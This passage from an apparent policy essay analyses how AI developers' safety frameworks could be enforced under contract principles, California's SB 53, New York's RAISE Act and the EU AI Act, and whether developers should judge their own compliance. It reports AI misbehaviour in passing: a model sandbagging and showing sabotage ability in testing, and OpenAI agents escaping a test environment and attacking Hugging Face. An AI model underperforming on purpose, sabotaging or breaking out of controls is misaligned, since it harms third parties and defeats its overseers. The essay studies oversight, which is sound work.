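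OpenAI did have some evidence that the model was well behaved, which is another claim the framework accepts. Its monitoring suggested that the model had little tendency towards misalignment. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found low rates of deception, but also found that the model sometimes underperformed on purpose and was better at sabotage than earlier models. OpenAI might have built a case from this evidence, but it did not present one in the system card.

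OpenAI holds all the records that would settle this question. If it had completed a Safeguards Report on misalignment, it could easily show the report to a reviewer in private. A decider who remained unsure should therefore find against OpenAI, because the most likely reason for not producing the report is that it doesn't exist.

### Whether ambiguity should count against the drafter

When ordinary methods of interpretation leave a contract's wording unclear, contract law has a rule called *contra proferentem* ("against the one who puts it forward"). Under California's Civil Code, courts are to interpret uncertain language against the party who caused the uncertainty. The rule works roughly like the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses when the evidence doesn't settle a question of fact.

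Courts interpret ambiguous wording against the party that drafted it only as a last resort. They first consider the ordinary meaning of the words, the rest of the document and any evidence of what the parties intended. In *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court would not let a court use this rule to infer that a company had agreed to class arbitration, because applying the rule does not show what anyone intended.

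Under this rule, OpenAI's admission of ambiguity would not help it. OpenAI loses on the text if Calvin is right that the text is clear, and loses because it wrote the text if the text is ambiguous. To avoid this, it would have to persuade the decider that its reading was clearly the better one, which is difficult after publicly conceding that the wording could give the opposite impression.

There are reasonable objections to applying the rule to a voluntary promise. The public paid nothing for OpenAI's framework, and few people can show that they relied on it. A developer that expects critics to hold it to the strictest reading of every sentence may promise less, or promise only "appropriate measures". That is a real drawback, since nobody forced OpenAI to write such a detailed framework.

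But the case for the rule is stronger. Courts apply it most readily to standard contracts, such as insurance policies, because the customer had no say in the wording, and the public had no say in OpenAI's wording either. Without the rule, a developer can get credit for the strict reading when it publishes a framework and then use the lenient one when it wants to release a model. A developer can also easily avoid having the rule applied against it by publishing a clarification before the requirement applies to any of its models.

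The rule suits decisions about what a developer must do next, or whether it can claim to have kept its promise. It is less suited to setting the size of a fine. Courts usually read an unclear criminal law in favour of the accused, who could not have known what it prohibited. OpenAI has a weaker claim to that protection because it wrote its own text, but a first good-faith misreading still deserves a smaller penalty than a deliberate breach. Critics should also have to offer a reading that a sensible person could have held before the dispute.

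### Breaches that records can prove

A procedural breach is a failure to take a promised step, such as running a test by a certain date, writing a report or getting the board's approval. Records are usually enough to prove one. A substantive breach is a failure to reach a promised standard. OpenAI, for example, promises that safeguards will "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Deciding whether a standard like this was met takes judgment, and two competent reviewers with the same records may disagree.

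In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had run tests after its three-month limit, which was a procedural breach. Proving the breach required only the limit and the dates of two tests. Anthropic's view that the delay posed little risk could affect how people responded to the breach, but not whether it had occurred.

The other shortfalls Anthropic reported are harder to classify. Its records could show which techniques the testers had left out, but whether leaving them out breached the commitment depends on how hard the policy required the testers to try. An expert would have to judge the design of the tests to establish that the tests did not support the required safety margin.

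A numerical limit makes a breach easier to prove, but a developer can still dispute whether the limit applies. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, gives an example in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Nobody needed to dispute the score, only the limit's scope. If xAI's framework did not contain an exception for coding models, xAI should lose that argument.

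Google's framework relies more on judgment, because it promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google released an updated version of its Deep Think reasoning mode that scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. That increase was large enough to make it easy to judge as material. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson first said the older model's evaluations applied, and later said Google had done additional ones. Dated records of the additional evaluations would show whether Google ran them before the release.

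What each side should have to prove depends on whether the alleged breach is procedural or substantive. In both cases the critic should keep the burden of persuasion, partly because a breach is the developer's own conduct. But a critic who alleges a procedural breach should need only to point to the promised step and the lack of any public sign that the developer took it. The developer should then have to produce the record, and lose if it cannot. For a substantive breach, the critic should have to identify a particular weakness, such as an attack the safeguards do not stop. The decider can then ask whether a reasonable reviewer could have found the safeguards sufficient.

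A drafter can make a promise easier to enforce by turning a standard into a series of steps. OpenAI's framework partly does this by requiring a written report and a review by the Safety Advisory Group. But a developer may complete every step and still release a model with poor safeguards, so steps can't replace the standard altogether.

### Changing the promise before breaking it

A developer can amend its own safety framework, whereas a party to a contract usually cannot change its duties without the other party's agreement. Johnston acknowledged that even SB 53 lets companies change their plans as needed, provided they do not violate the plans or lie about them. A developer that expects to miss a requirement can therefore avoid a breach by weakening the requirement first.

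Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. The standard no longer required the company to be able to stop theft by employees who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic presented the change as minor and argued that theft of the weights contributed little to the risks ASL-3 was meant to address. Ryan Greenblatt replied that the exemption might cover a large share of the technical staff. He also doubted that a company could keep out organised criminals without meeting the older standard, since hackers often break in through an employee's access.

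Anthropic made a much larger change on 24 February 2026, when it adopted version 3.0 of its policy and dropped its commitment to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Gallagher quotes two reasons for the change. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, wrote that the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable findings as a result.

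Critics accepted that the pressure was real but drew a different conclusion. In 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns. Gallagher argues that the policy failed because it bound only Anthropic, and that the remedy is minimum standards for every company. Karnofsky's account is also a reason to be more sceptical of earlier findings that a model had not crossed a threshold, even if each finding was made honestly.

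An honest revision is one that the developer would have made even if the old rule had not been about to cost it something. Nobody can observe that directly, but a decider can ask four questions:

1. Did the developer publish the change before it had reason to expect that the old rule would affect a particular model?
2. Does its reason depend on something it learned after making the promise?
3. Did it disclose whether it was meeting the old rule?
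4. Did it keep the old rule for models it was already testing?

If the answer to the first question is yes, the change is probably honest. If the answer is no, the developer should have to justify the change with its answers to the other questions, because only the developer knows why it acted. If it can't, the old rule should still apply to the model concerned.

Anthropic's change of May 2025 does badly on this test. By 14 May the company must have known that Opus 4 might need ASL-3 protection, and it applied the narrower standard to that model. It published the change, but outsiders could not tell whether its security would have met the older standard. The timing doesn't prove a bad motive, since a company is also most likely to notice that part of a standard is impractical when it is preparing to apply it. Anthropic could have removed much of the suspicion by stating which of the old requirements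 it did not meet.

Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment is easier to defend. On balance it looks like an honest revision, although it removed a protection that critics had good reason to value. There is no public evidence that Anthropic was about to have to pause in February 2026, and it announced the change openly. It had also learned since 2023 that its tests often gave unclear results and that the policy put pressure on the people interpreting them. Competition is a weaker reason for the change, because Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise.

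In its note about GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI interpreted its commitment rather than amending it, but the effect was similar. It published the note on the day it released the model, when the stricter reading would already have required safeguards. OpenAI said it had only recently noticed the ambiguity, which may well be true, and it was candid about the limits of its monitoring. It could still have followed the stricter reading for this model, by limiting internal use until the safeguards were ready, and changed the wording for the next one.

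## What the law requires each side to prove

California, New York and the European Union have each turned parts of AI developers' safety frameworks into legal duties. Under all three laws, an authority that accuses a developer of a breach has to prove it. None of the laws requires a developer to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. They differ most in how the authority can get the evidence.

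| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act, most capable models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| What the developer must provide | Published framework and a report on each new model | The same, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | Notice to the Commission, technical documents and risk assessments |
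| Who can bring a case | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
| Who must prove a breach | Attorney General | Attorney General | Commission |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | More likely than not | Not specified, but doubt favours the company |
| Who decides | Court | Court | Commission, subject to review by the EU's courts |
| Highest penalty for a breach | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

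The three laws mostly do not specify who must prove a breach or how strong the proof must be, so the entries on these questions come mainly from general legal rules.

### Proving a breach in California

AGORA, a database of AI laws, has an unofficial copy of the enacted text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). SB 53 applies in full to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how they choose their own danger thresholds, test whether models reach them and apply safeguards. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

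SB 53 does not specify who must prove that a developer broke its framework, so California's Evidence Code applies. Each side must prove that the facts essential to its own claim or defence are more likely than not true, unless another law sets a different standard. The state therefore has to prove what the framework required and that the developer did not do it. It does not have to prove that the model was dangerous or that the breach was deliberate, though the penalty depends on how severe the violation was.

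General law also gives the state some help when only the developer has the evidence. In *Morris v. Williams* (1967), the California Supreme Court held that a party with special knowledge of an essential fact must produce the evidence, even if the other side is making the claim. Under the Evidence Code, courts should also distrust weak evidence from a party that could have produced something stronger. If a developer promises in its framework to write a risk assessment before every release and can't produce one, a court could therefore conclude that it never wrote one.

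SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how they manage it, or whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts statements that were "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers added this exception in amendments that also lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million.

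The developer would probably have to prove that the exception applies, because the developer is relying on it. This is how the judge in *Akorn* preferred to divide the burden. The developer would need to show that its claim was both honest and reasonable, so a sincere claim that nobody had checked would not qualify.

The good-faith exception covers only statements. If a developer misreads its framework, leaves out a required safeguard and announces that it has complied, the announcement is lawful as long as the mistake was honest and reasonable. But the developer has still failed to comply with its framework and could be fined for that. Good faith would therefore not be a complete defence in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex.

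Vague promises are a bigger obstacle for the state. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies on how well their frameworks defined how much risk the company would tolerate, and every company scored below 25 percent. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. That makes substantive breaches hard to prove, especially if the framework lets the developer decide what is acceptable.

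SB 53 requires a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the change, with a justification, within 30 days, but it sets no test for whether the justification is good enough. Under this deadline, a developer could also weaken a safeguard on 1 March, release a model on 5 March and publish the change on 30 March. The state would then need internal records to establish which version of the framework applied when the model was released.

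### Which promises the law can reach

OpenAI and Anthropic have designated documents other than their best-known frameworks for compliance with SB 53. On 28 May 2026, more than three months after the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute began, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to cover its legal obligations and identified it as the company's framework under the Californian law. OpenAI (2026) described the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

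Anthropic had already made a similar division before SB 53 took effect. It announced that it would use its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and that its Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy". It also wrote that the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments. That is true of commitments in a compliance framework, but Anthropic's promises about delaying when it leads its competitors are in the voluntary policy.

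The division matters because the legal document can be much less specific. OpenAI's Governance Framework does not contain the safeguard rule at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. It covers models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" models it uses internally. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold by a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". As an example of past caution, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, but it does not promise to do so again.

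Some promises in the Governance Framework would be easier to enforce. For example, OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. If it released a model without such a document, the state could prove a breach without asking a court to judge the model's safety.

The state could argue that the voluntary documents also count as frameworks under SB 53. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and both the Preparedness Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy fit that description. The companies would answer that the law requires each of them to publish "a" framework and that they have clearly identified which document it is. They probably have the better argument, since developers would have a reason to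 publish fewer safety documents if they had to obey all of them. But a court might be less receptive to that argument if a company's legal framework didn't adequately cover the subjects SB 53 lists, or if it relied on the voluntary document for essential details. OpenAI's Governance Framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more on how the company decides about releases.

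The ban on false statements covers more than the duty to comply does. A developer that falsely claimed to have followed its voluntary policy would be making a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, whichever document contained the promise. So Anthropic could probably depart from its voluntary policy without violating SB 53, as long as it did not mislead anyone about doing so. To show a violation, a critic would have to prove both that Anthropic broke its promise and that it misled people about it.

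### The burden shift for whistleblowers

SB 53 moves the burden of proof to the developer in one kind of case, when an employee claims that the company punished them for raising a safety concern. The employee must first show that the protected report more likely than not contributed to the company's action. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

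Suppose a developer dismisses a safety researcher two weeks after she tells the Attorney General about a skipped test. A judge thinks there is a 60 percent chance that her report contributed to the dismissal, which is enough to shift the burden of proof to the company. The company produces poor performance reviews, and the judge thinks there is a 65 percent chance that it would have dismissed her anyway. That would meet the ordinary standard, but under the "clear and convincing" standard the company probably loses.

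While the case is open, a court can also protect the employee with a temporary order if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. An appeal does not suspend the order. SB 53 has no comparable rule for models, so a developer accused of breaking its framework can keep selling the model while the state prepares its case, unless another law gives a court reason to intervene.

Legislators wrote a detailed burden shift for whistleblowers but none for the penalty provisions, so a court is unlikely to read one into them. The whistleblower rules may still help the state prove other breaches. An employee who reports to the Attorney General needs only reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law, and may know exactly which records the state should request. But these rules cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety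 incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed the skipped test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### Where New York differs

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Most of the act's rules on frameworks and false statements match California's, including the good-faith exception. Like California's law, the act does not assign the burden of proof in penalty cases, and New York's ordinary civil rule gives the same result.

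The biggest difference for questions of proof is in incident reporting. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. The amended text published by the New York State Senate gives a developer 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Under the New York text, a developer therefore can't postpone its duty to report by declining to reach a conclusion. If its engineers have logs on Monday that would convince a reasonable person, the 72 hours start then, even if its managers don't accept the finding until a week later. To prove a breach, the state would need only the logs and evidence of who had seen them.

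New York also requires the framework to describe the developer's practices "in detail", which gives the state a basis for challenging one that lacks substance. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules and consider further reporting requirements. According to the penalty and registration provisions published by the New York State Senate, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with that office. The office can itself impose a fine of $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement, after notice and a hearing. These violations are easy to prove, but the statement covers the company's ownership and contacts, not the safety of its models.

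However, New York's final text omits the whistleblower protections that lawmakers had considered, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state will have stronger reporting rules than California, but employees who might reveal that a report was late will not benefit from the same burden shift.

### The European presumption

A legal presumption makes proof of one fact count as proof of another. If it is rebuttable, the other side can still disprove the second fact. The EU AI Act uses a rebuttable presumption to decide which general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which gives their developers extra duties. If a developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model, the Act presumes the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

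Suppose a European company trains a general-purpose model with 150 billion parameters, or weights, on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text). A common estimate of the computing used is six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.35 × 10^25.

The model uses more computing than the European threshold but less than a seventh of California's. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the European threshold or learning that it will. The Commission doesn't have to show that the model can do anything dangerous, because the amount of computing is enough.

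The company may submit with its notification "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. Suppose the company designed the model mainly for translation, and it solves 35 percent of a set of science and programming problems of which the leading models solve 90 percent. The Commission may suspect that the score is low because the testers made too little effort. If the company then shows that better prompts and tools raise the score only to 45 percent, it has a fairly strong case. If the company tested the model only with simple prompts, nobody can tell how far it trails the leading models, and the company loses because it has not demonstrated its claim.

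The company therefore has both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion. Delay also hurts the company, because the Act sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not suspend the company's duties in the meantime. The natural reading is that the presumption applies until the Commission accepts the company's arguments. If the Commission rejects them, the company must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can challenge the rejection in the EU's courts.

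For a model below the computing threshold, the burden falls on the Commission. It can still designate the model as one with systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, but it must justify the designation using criteria such as the model's abilities and number of users. This partly answers the objection that computing power is a poor guide to danger, because the threshold determines who must argue first, and either side can try to show that it gives the wrong result for a particular model.

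A weakness of the rebuttal is that it depends largely on how a model compares with the leading models. As those improve, the translation model may become easier to exempt even though its abilities haven't changed. If it could already help someone make a toxin, it would still be dangerous even if it were well behind them.

### What the Commission can demand

The presumption determines which duties apply, but it does not prove that a company has broken them. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Developers that sign it agree to adopt a safety framework and report on their models. OpenAI's Governance Framework is also the public summary of the framework that OpenAI keeps under the Code.

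Until formal European standards exist, a developer that signs the Code and follows it can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. Signing does not create a presumption of compliance, which the Act reserves for developers that follow those standards. Refusing to sign, as Meta did, is not itself a breach, but the developer must then explain more, because it has to show that it has other adequate means of meeting its duties.

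In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a US federal law that would separate compliance from liability even more clearly. Complying with the federal rules would not create immunity, a safe harbour or "a presumption against liability" under state law. A developer could cite its compliance as evidence that it had been careful, but an injured person would not have to overcome a presumption in the developer's favour.

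Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the European duties. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through its ordinary interface or other technical means, including source code. It can also require the developer to reduce a risk or, if necessary, withdraw the model.

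A developer that withholds information, gives misleading answers or refuses access can be fined on the same scale as one that breaks its main safety duties, up to €600 million for a company with €20 billion in annual turnover. The Commission can therefore impose a large fine for withholding a test result without proving that the model was dangerous.

Before imposing any of these fines, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and must let the developer respond to the preliminary findings. The AI Act doesn't specify a standard of proof. In competition cases, the EU's courts require the Commission to prove the infringement and give the company the benefit of the doubt, and they would probably do something similar under the AI Act.

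A company does not get the benefit of the doubt merely by suggesting that the evidence against it might be wrong. In *E.ON Energie v Commission* (2012), the energy company E.ON challenged a €38 million fine for a broken seal. Commission inspectors had sealed a room of documents overnight during a competition inquiry, and found signs the next day that somebody had disturbed the seal. E.ON suggested that the seal might have given a false result. The EU Court of Justice ruled that once the Commission had evidence that was sufficient in principle, E.ON had to prove both that the alleged problem existed and that it undermined the evidence. If the court applied that reasoning to AI, a developer disputing an apparently sound evaluation would have to show what was wrong with that evaluation, not just that benchmarks are sometimes wrong.

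### Enforcement after the Hugging Face attack

The most important American case so far, California's suit against OpenAI, does not depend on proving that the company breached its framework. The state sued on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face, which began when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment. It alleges a public nuisance and a violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices (Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

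These claims partly avoid the problem of which framework is binding. If OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict controls, the state can try to prove that the assurance was misleading, even if it did not appear in a document written for SB 53. The penalties are smaller, at $2,500 per violation according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), so 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. But the state also wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported. Those remedies could cost the company far more than the fines.

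The state still has to prove its claims, and it complains that OpenAI has most of the evidence. It alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing and that the company has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state says in its complaint that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, and was cooperating with the Attorney General. If a judge orders OpenAI to hand over the records, the lawsuit may reveal more than SB 53's reporting rules have. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the allegations or imposed a penalty under SB 53.

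Fifteen other attorneys general had tried a more informal approach in a letter of 3 August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They asked OpenAI to stop certain tests of its models' hacking abilities "unless and until OpenAI shows" that it could run them in a controlled and responsible way. They wanted OpenAI to carry the burden of proof and a pause to be the default, but a letter can't impose either. To force OpenAI to stop, the states would have had to persuade a court, and they cited consumer-protection and privacy laws rather than any duty to follow a safety framework.

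More practically, the letter asked OpenAI to preserve 11 kinds of material, including records of earlier intrusions and staff concerns about safeguards, and warned of penalties if it didn't. Such a request makes it harder for a company to say later that it no longer has the records. If the company destroys evidence after such a warning, a court may allow the inference that the evidence was unfavourable.

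The attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Most of the law's incident rules require death, injury or catastrophic damage. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, but the state would have to prove that the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and that it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

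On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Breaches would be easier to prove because the state would not have to wait for physical harm, and it could bring a case over missing monitoring records without reconstructing everything a model had done.

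Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, objected that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought the protections might be necessary as models improve (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). SB 53's revenue threshold already exempts small developers from most of its duties, so the objection is weaker if the new rules keep that threshold. OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, when it was unclear whether lawmakers had time to act on it.

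## Whether the party bound should judge itself

Most conditional safety commitments are self-judging. The developer decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, even in California and New York, where the state can punish it for breaking its safety framework. Under a purely voluntary policy, the developer also decides whether it kept its promise.

### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

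Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company's own experts assess the risks and draft each Risk Report. Colleagues look for gaps in the draft, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic designed to have no financial stake in the company, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only if the decision depends heavily on how much risk other companies' models would pose anyway.

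Anthropic has not specified who determines whether a decision depends heavily on that argument. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls about what the policy means, so one of the two people whose decision might need board approval can also conclude that it doesn't. Anthropic has a better rule for redactions. A Risk Report counts as significantly redacted if any one of the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust thinks so. The same rule would work for determining whether a decision needs board approval.

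The officer also receives complaints that the company has broken its policy. Staff can complain to another executive instead, and a complaint about the officer can go to a board member. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report without redactions, which makes it harder to hide a weak argument inside the company.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The group can recommend releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards, but the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). In 2024, OpenAI also turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent committee of the board. Its members are independent of the company's managers, though they still belong to OpenAI. The committee can delay a release over safety concerns,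 according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*.

OpenAI once shared part of this decision with Microsoft. OpenAI (2023) described a joint Deployment Safety Board that had to approve either company's decision to deploy a model above a certain level of capability, but had no authority over training. Microsoft was also a major investor in OpenAI, so both companies stood to gain from a release.

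OpenAI's arrangements may soon change. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework and would involve outside organisations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It had apparently not published the new version by early December. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, the decision was still internal. Staff may review their findings with the Safety Advisory Group, and the board committee oversees them.

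OpenAI has also reorganised the staff who assess the most serious risks. The Financial Times reported that it had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, which OpenAI denied. Neither disputes that senior people in existing teams now handle biological and cyber risks. OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) gives arguments for and against the change. Specialists who work beside the engineers may be heard sooner than a central team whose warnings managers can set aside. But a single team could see all the risks together, and regulators or staff could hold it responsible for a finding. Under the new arrangement, outsiders will probably find it harder to reconstruct how OpenAI reached a decision.

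### The case against self-judgment

The maxim that nobody should be a judge in their own cause is centuries old. In *Dr. Bonham's Case* (1610), the English judge Edward Coke applied it to London's College of Physicians, which fined unlicensed doctors and was entitled to half of the fines. Applied to a safety commitment, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer has a stake in whether it finds that a trigger has occurred.
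2. A stake distorts people's judgment, even if they are honest.
3. Nothing inside the company reliably corrects the distortion.
4. Somebody else could judge the question competently and with less at stake.
5. So somebody else should judge it.

GovAI's researchers report that Anthropic itself has argued that its old policy created a perverse incentive. Finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to make that finding, and the public could have got a misleading picture of the risk. Anthropic used this argument to justify dropping its promise to pause, but it could equally have kept the promise and let someone else decide when it applied.

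The researchers also considered what would have happened if Anthropic had kept the promise and relied on its exception for careless competitors. Anthropic would have had a reason to argue that its models added little to the overall risk, even if they added a lot. Redrafting a commitment can therefore change which finding suits the developer, but the developer still has a stake in the finding as long as it could impose a significant burden.

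Courts treat the second step as nearly self-evident. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a conviction for possessing alcohol because the mayor who tried the case was paid $12 for a conviction and nothing for an acquittal. The Court did not require proof that he had been biased.

In an experiment reported in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the same papers from a dispute over a motorcycle accident. One person played the injured plaintiff and the other the defendant, and they tried to agree on a settlement. Each also guessed what a judge would award and earned a bonus for being close. The plaintiffs guessed considerably higher than the defendants. When people learned their roles only after reading the papers, this gap was smaller, and 6 percent of pairs failed to settle, compared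 with 28 percent of pairs who knew their roles beforehand.

The bias seems to enter while people read the evidence, so telling them afterwards to be fair may not remove it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's staff know which answer would be inconvenient before they see the test results.

An invented example shows how such a bias would affect the value of a finding. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models have crossed a threshold. An impartial judge recognises 160 of them and wrongly flags 80 of the other 800. A developer that wants very firm evidence before making a finding against its own interests recognises only 80 and wrongly flags 8.

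| | Impartial judge | Developer with a stake |
|---|---|---|
| "Crossed" findings that are right | 160 of 240 (67 percent) | 80 of 88 (91 percent) |
| "Not crossed" findings that are wrong | 40 of 760 (5 percent) | 120 of 912 (13 percent) |

In this example, outsiders should give the developer's admissions more weight than an impartial judge's findings, and the developer's denials less weight. Courts reason similarly when they accept second-hand evidence of a statement that harmed the speaker's interests.

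The third step is more debatable, because Anthropic does have internal checks. But many of the employees who see the full Risk Report presumably own shares in the company, so they have a stake too. Anthropic also makes the promise, amends it and explains to the public what it meant. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third. It released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025 without having fully done so. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that when a reporter asked about this, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. But in its current changelog, Anthropic lists the decision not to keep a promise of this kind under 31 March 2025, 52 days before the release.

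Anthropic judged itself more convincingly in October 2026. In February it had set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined, and had said it would measure this by comparing the two sets of findings. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) declared the goal complete nearly three months early, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September. Anthropic still assessed its own work, but it had chosen the measure before it knew the result, which leaves less room for the kind of bias that Babcock and her colleagues found.

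A reader quoted by Mowshowitz drew a harsher conclusion from Anthropic's change of policy, arguing that if the company doesn't trust itself to measure the capabilities that might trigger a pause, that is evidence against letting it govern itself at all. This goes a little too far, since a company can be bad at judging one kind of question and good at others. But it is hard to see how Anthropic could accept the argument about incentives for its old thresholds and reject it for any new threshold with serious consequences.

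### The case for self-judgment

The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule challenged the maxim itself in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012), pointing out that American public law routinely departs from it. Each house of Congress judges disputed elections of its own members, Congress sets its own pay, and judges often decide whether they are too biased to hear a case. Vermeule considered the maxim a half-truth because impartiality has drawbacks as well as benefits. An impartial decider may know less, do less or threaten the independence of the institution it judges. He argued that people designing institutions should weigh these drawbacks against the benefits, and will sometimes find that the interested party should decide.

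In the case of AI, the most obvious drawback of an outside judge is that it knows less about the model than the developer does. OpenAI based its first warning about Astra, in August 2026, on its own preliminary tests. It planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). If the decision had belonged to one of those organisations, it would have had to learn about the model first. Even after 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR was unsure how to interpret much of what it saw.

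A developer can also act faster than an outside panel. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's new monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity by a model. Staff can then shut down a training run the same day. A panel that has to assemble, read the records and hear both sides would take days at best, and the model could do a lot of damage in that time.

Secrecy matters because the evidence can be dangerous to share. Details of how a model gets past security controls would help attackers, and details of how a company trains its models would help its competitors. Anthropic has become more cautious even with its own staff. It used to share the full Risk Report with all employees who had regular clearance. Since July it has promised to share the unredacted version with at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted one with the rest. Each outside judge is another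 person who could leak the evidence or have it stolen.

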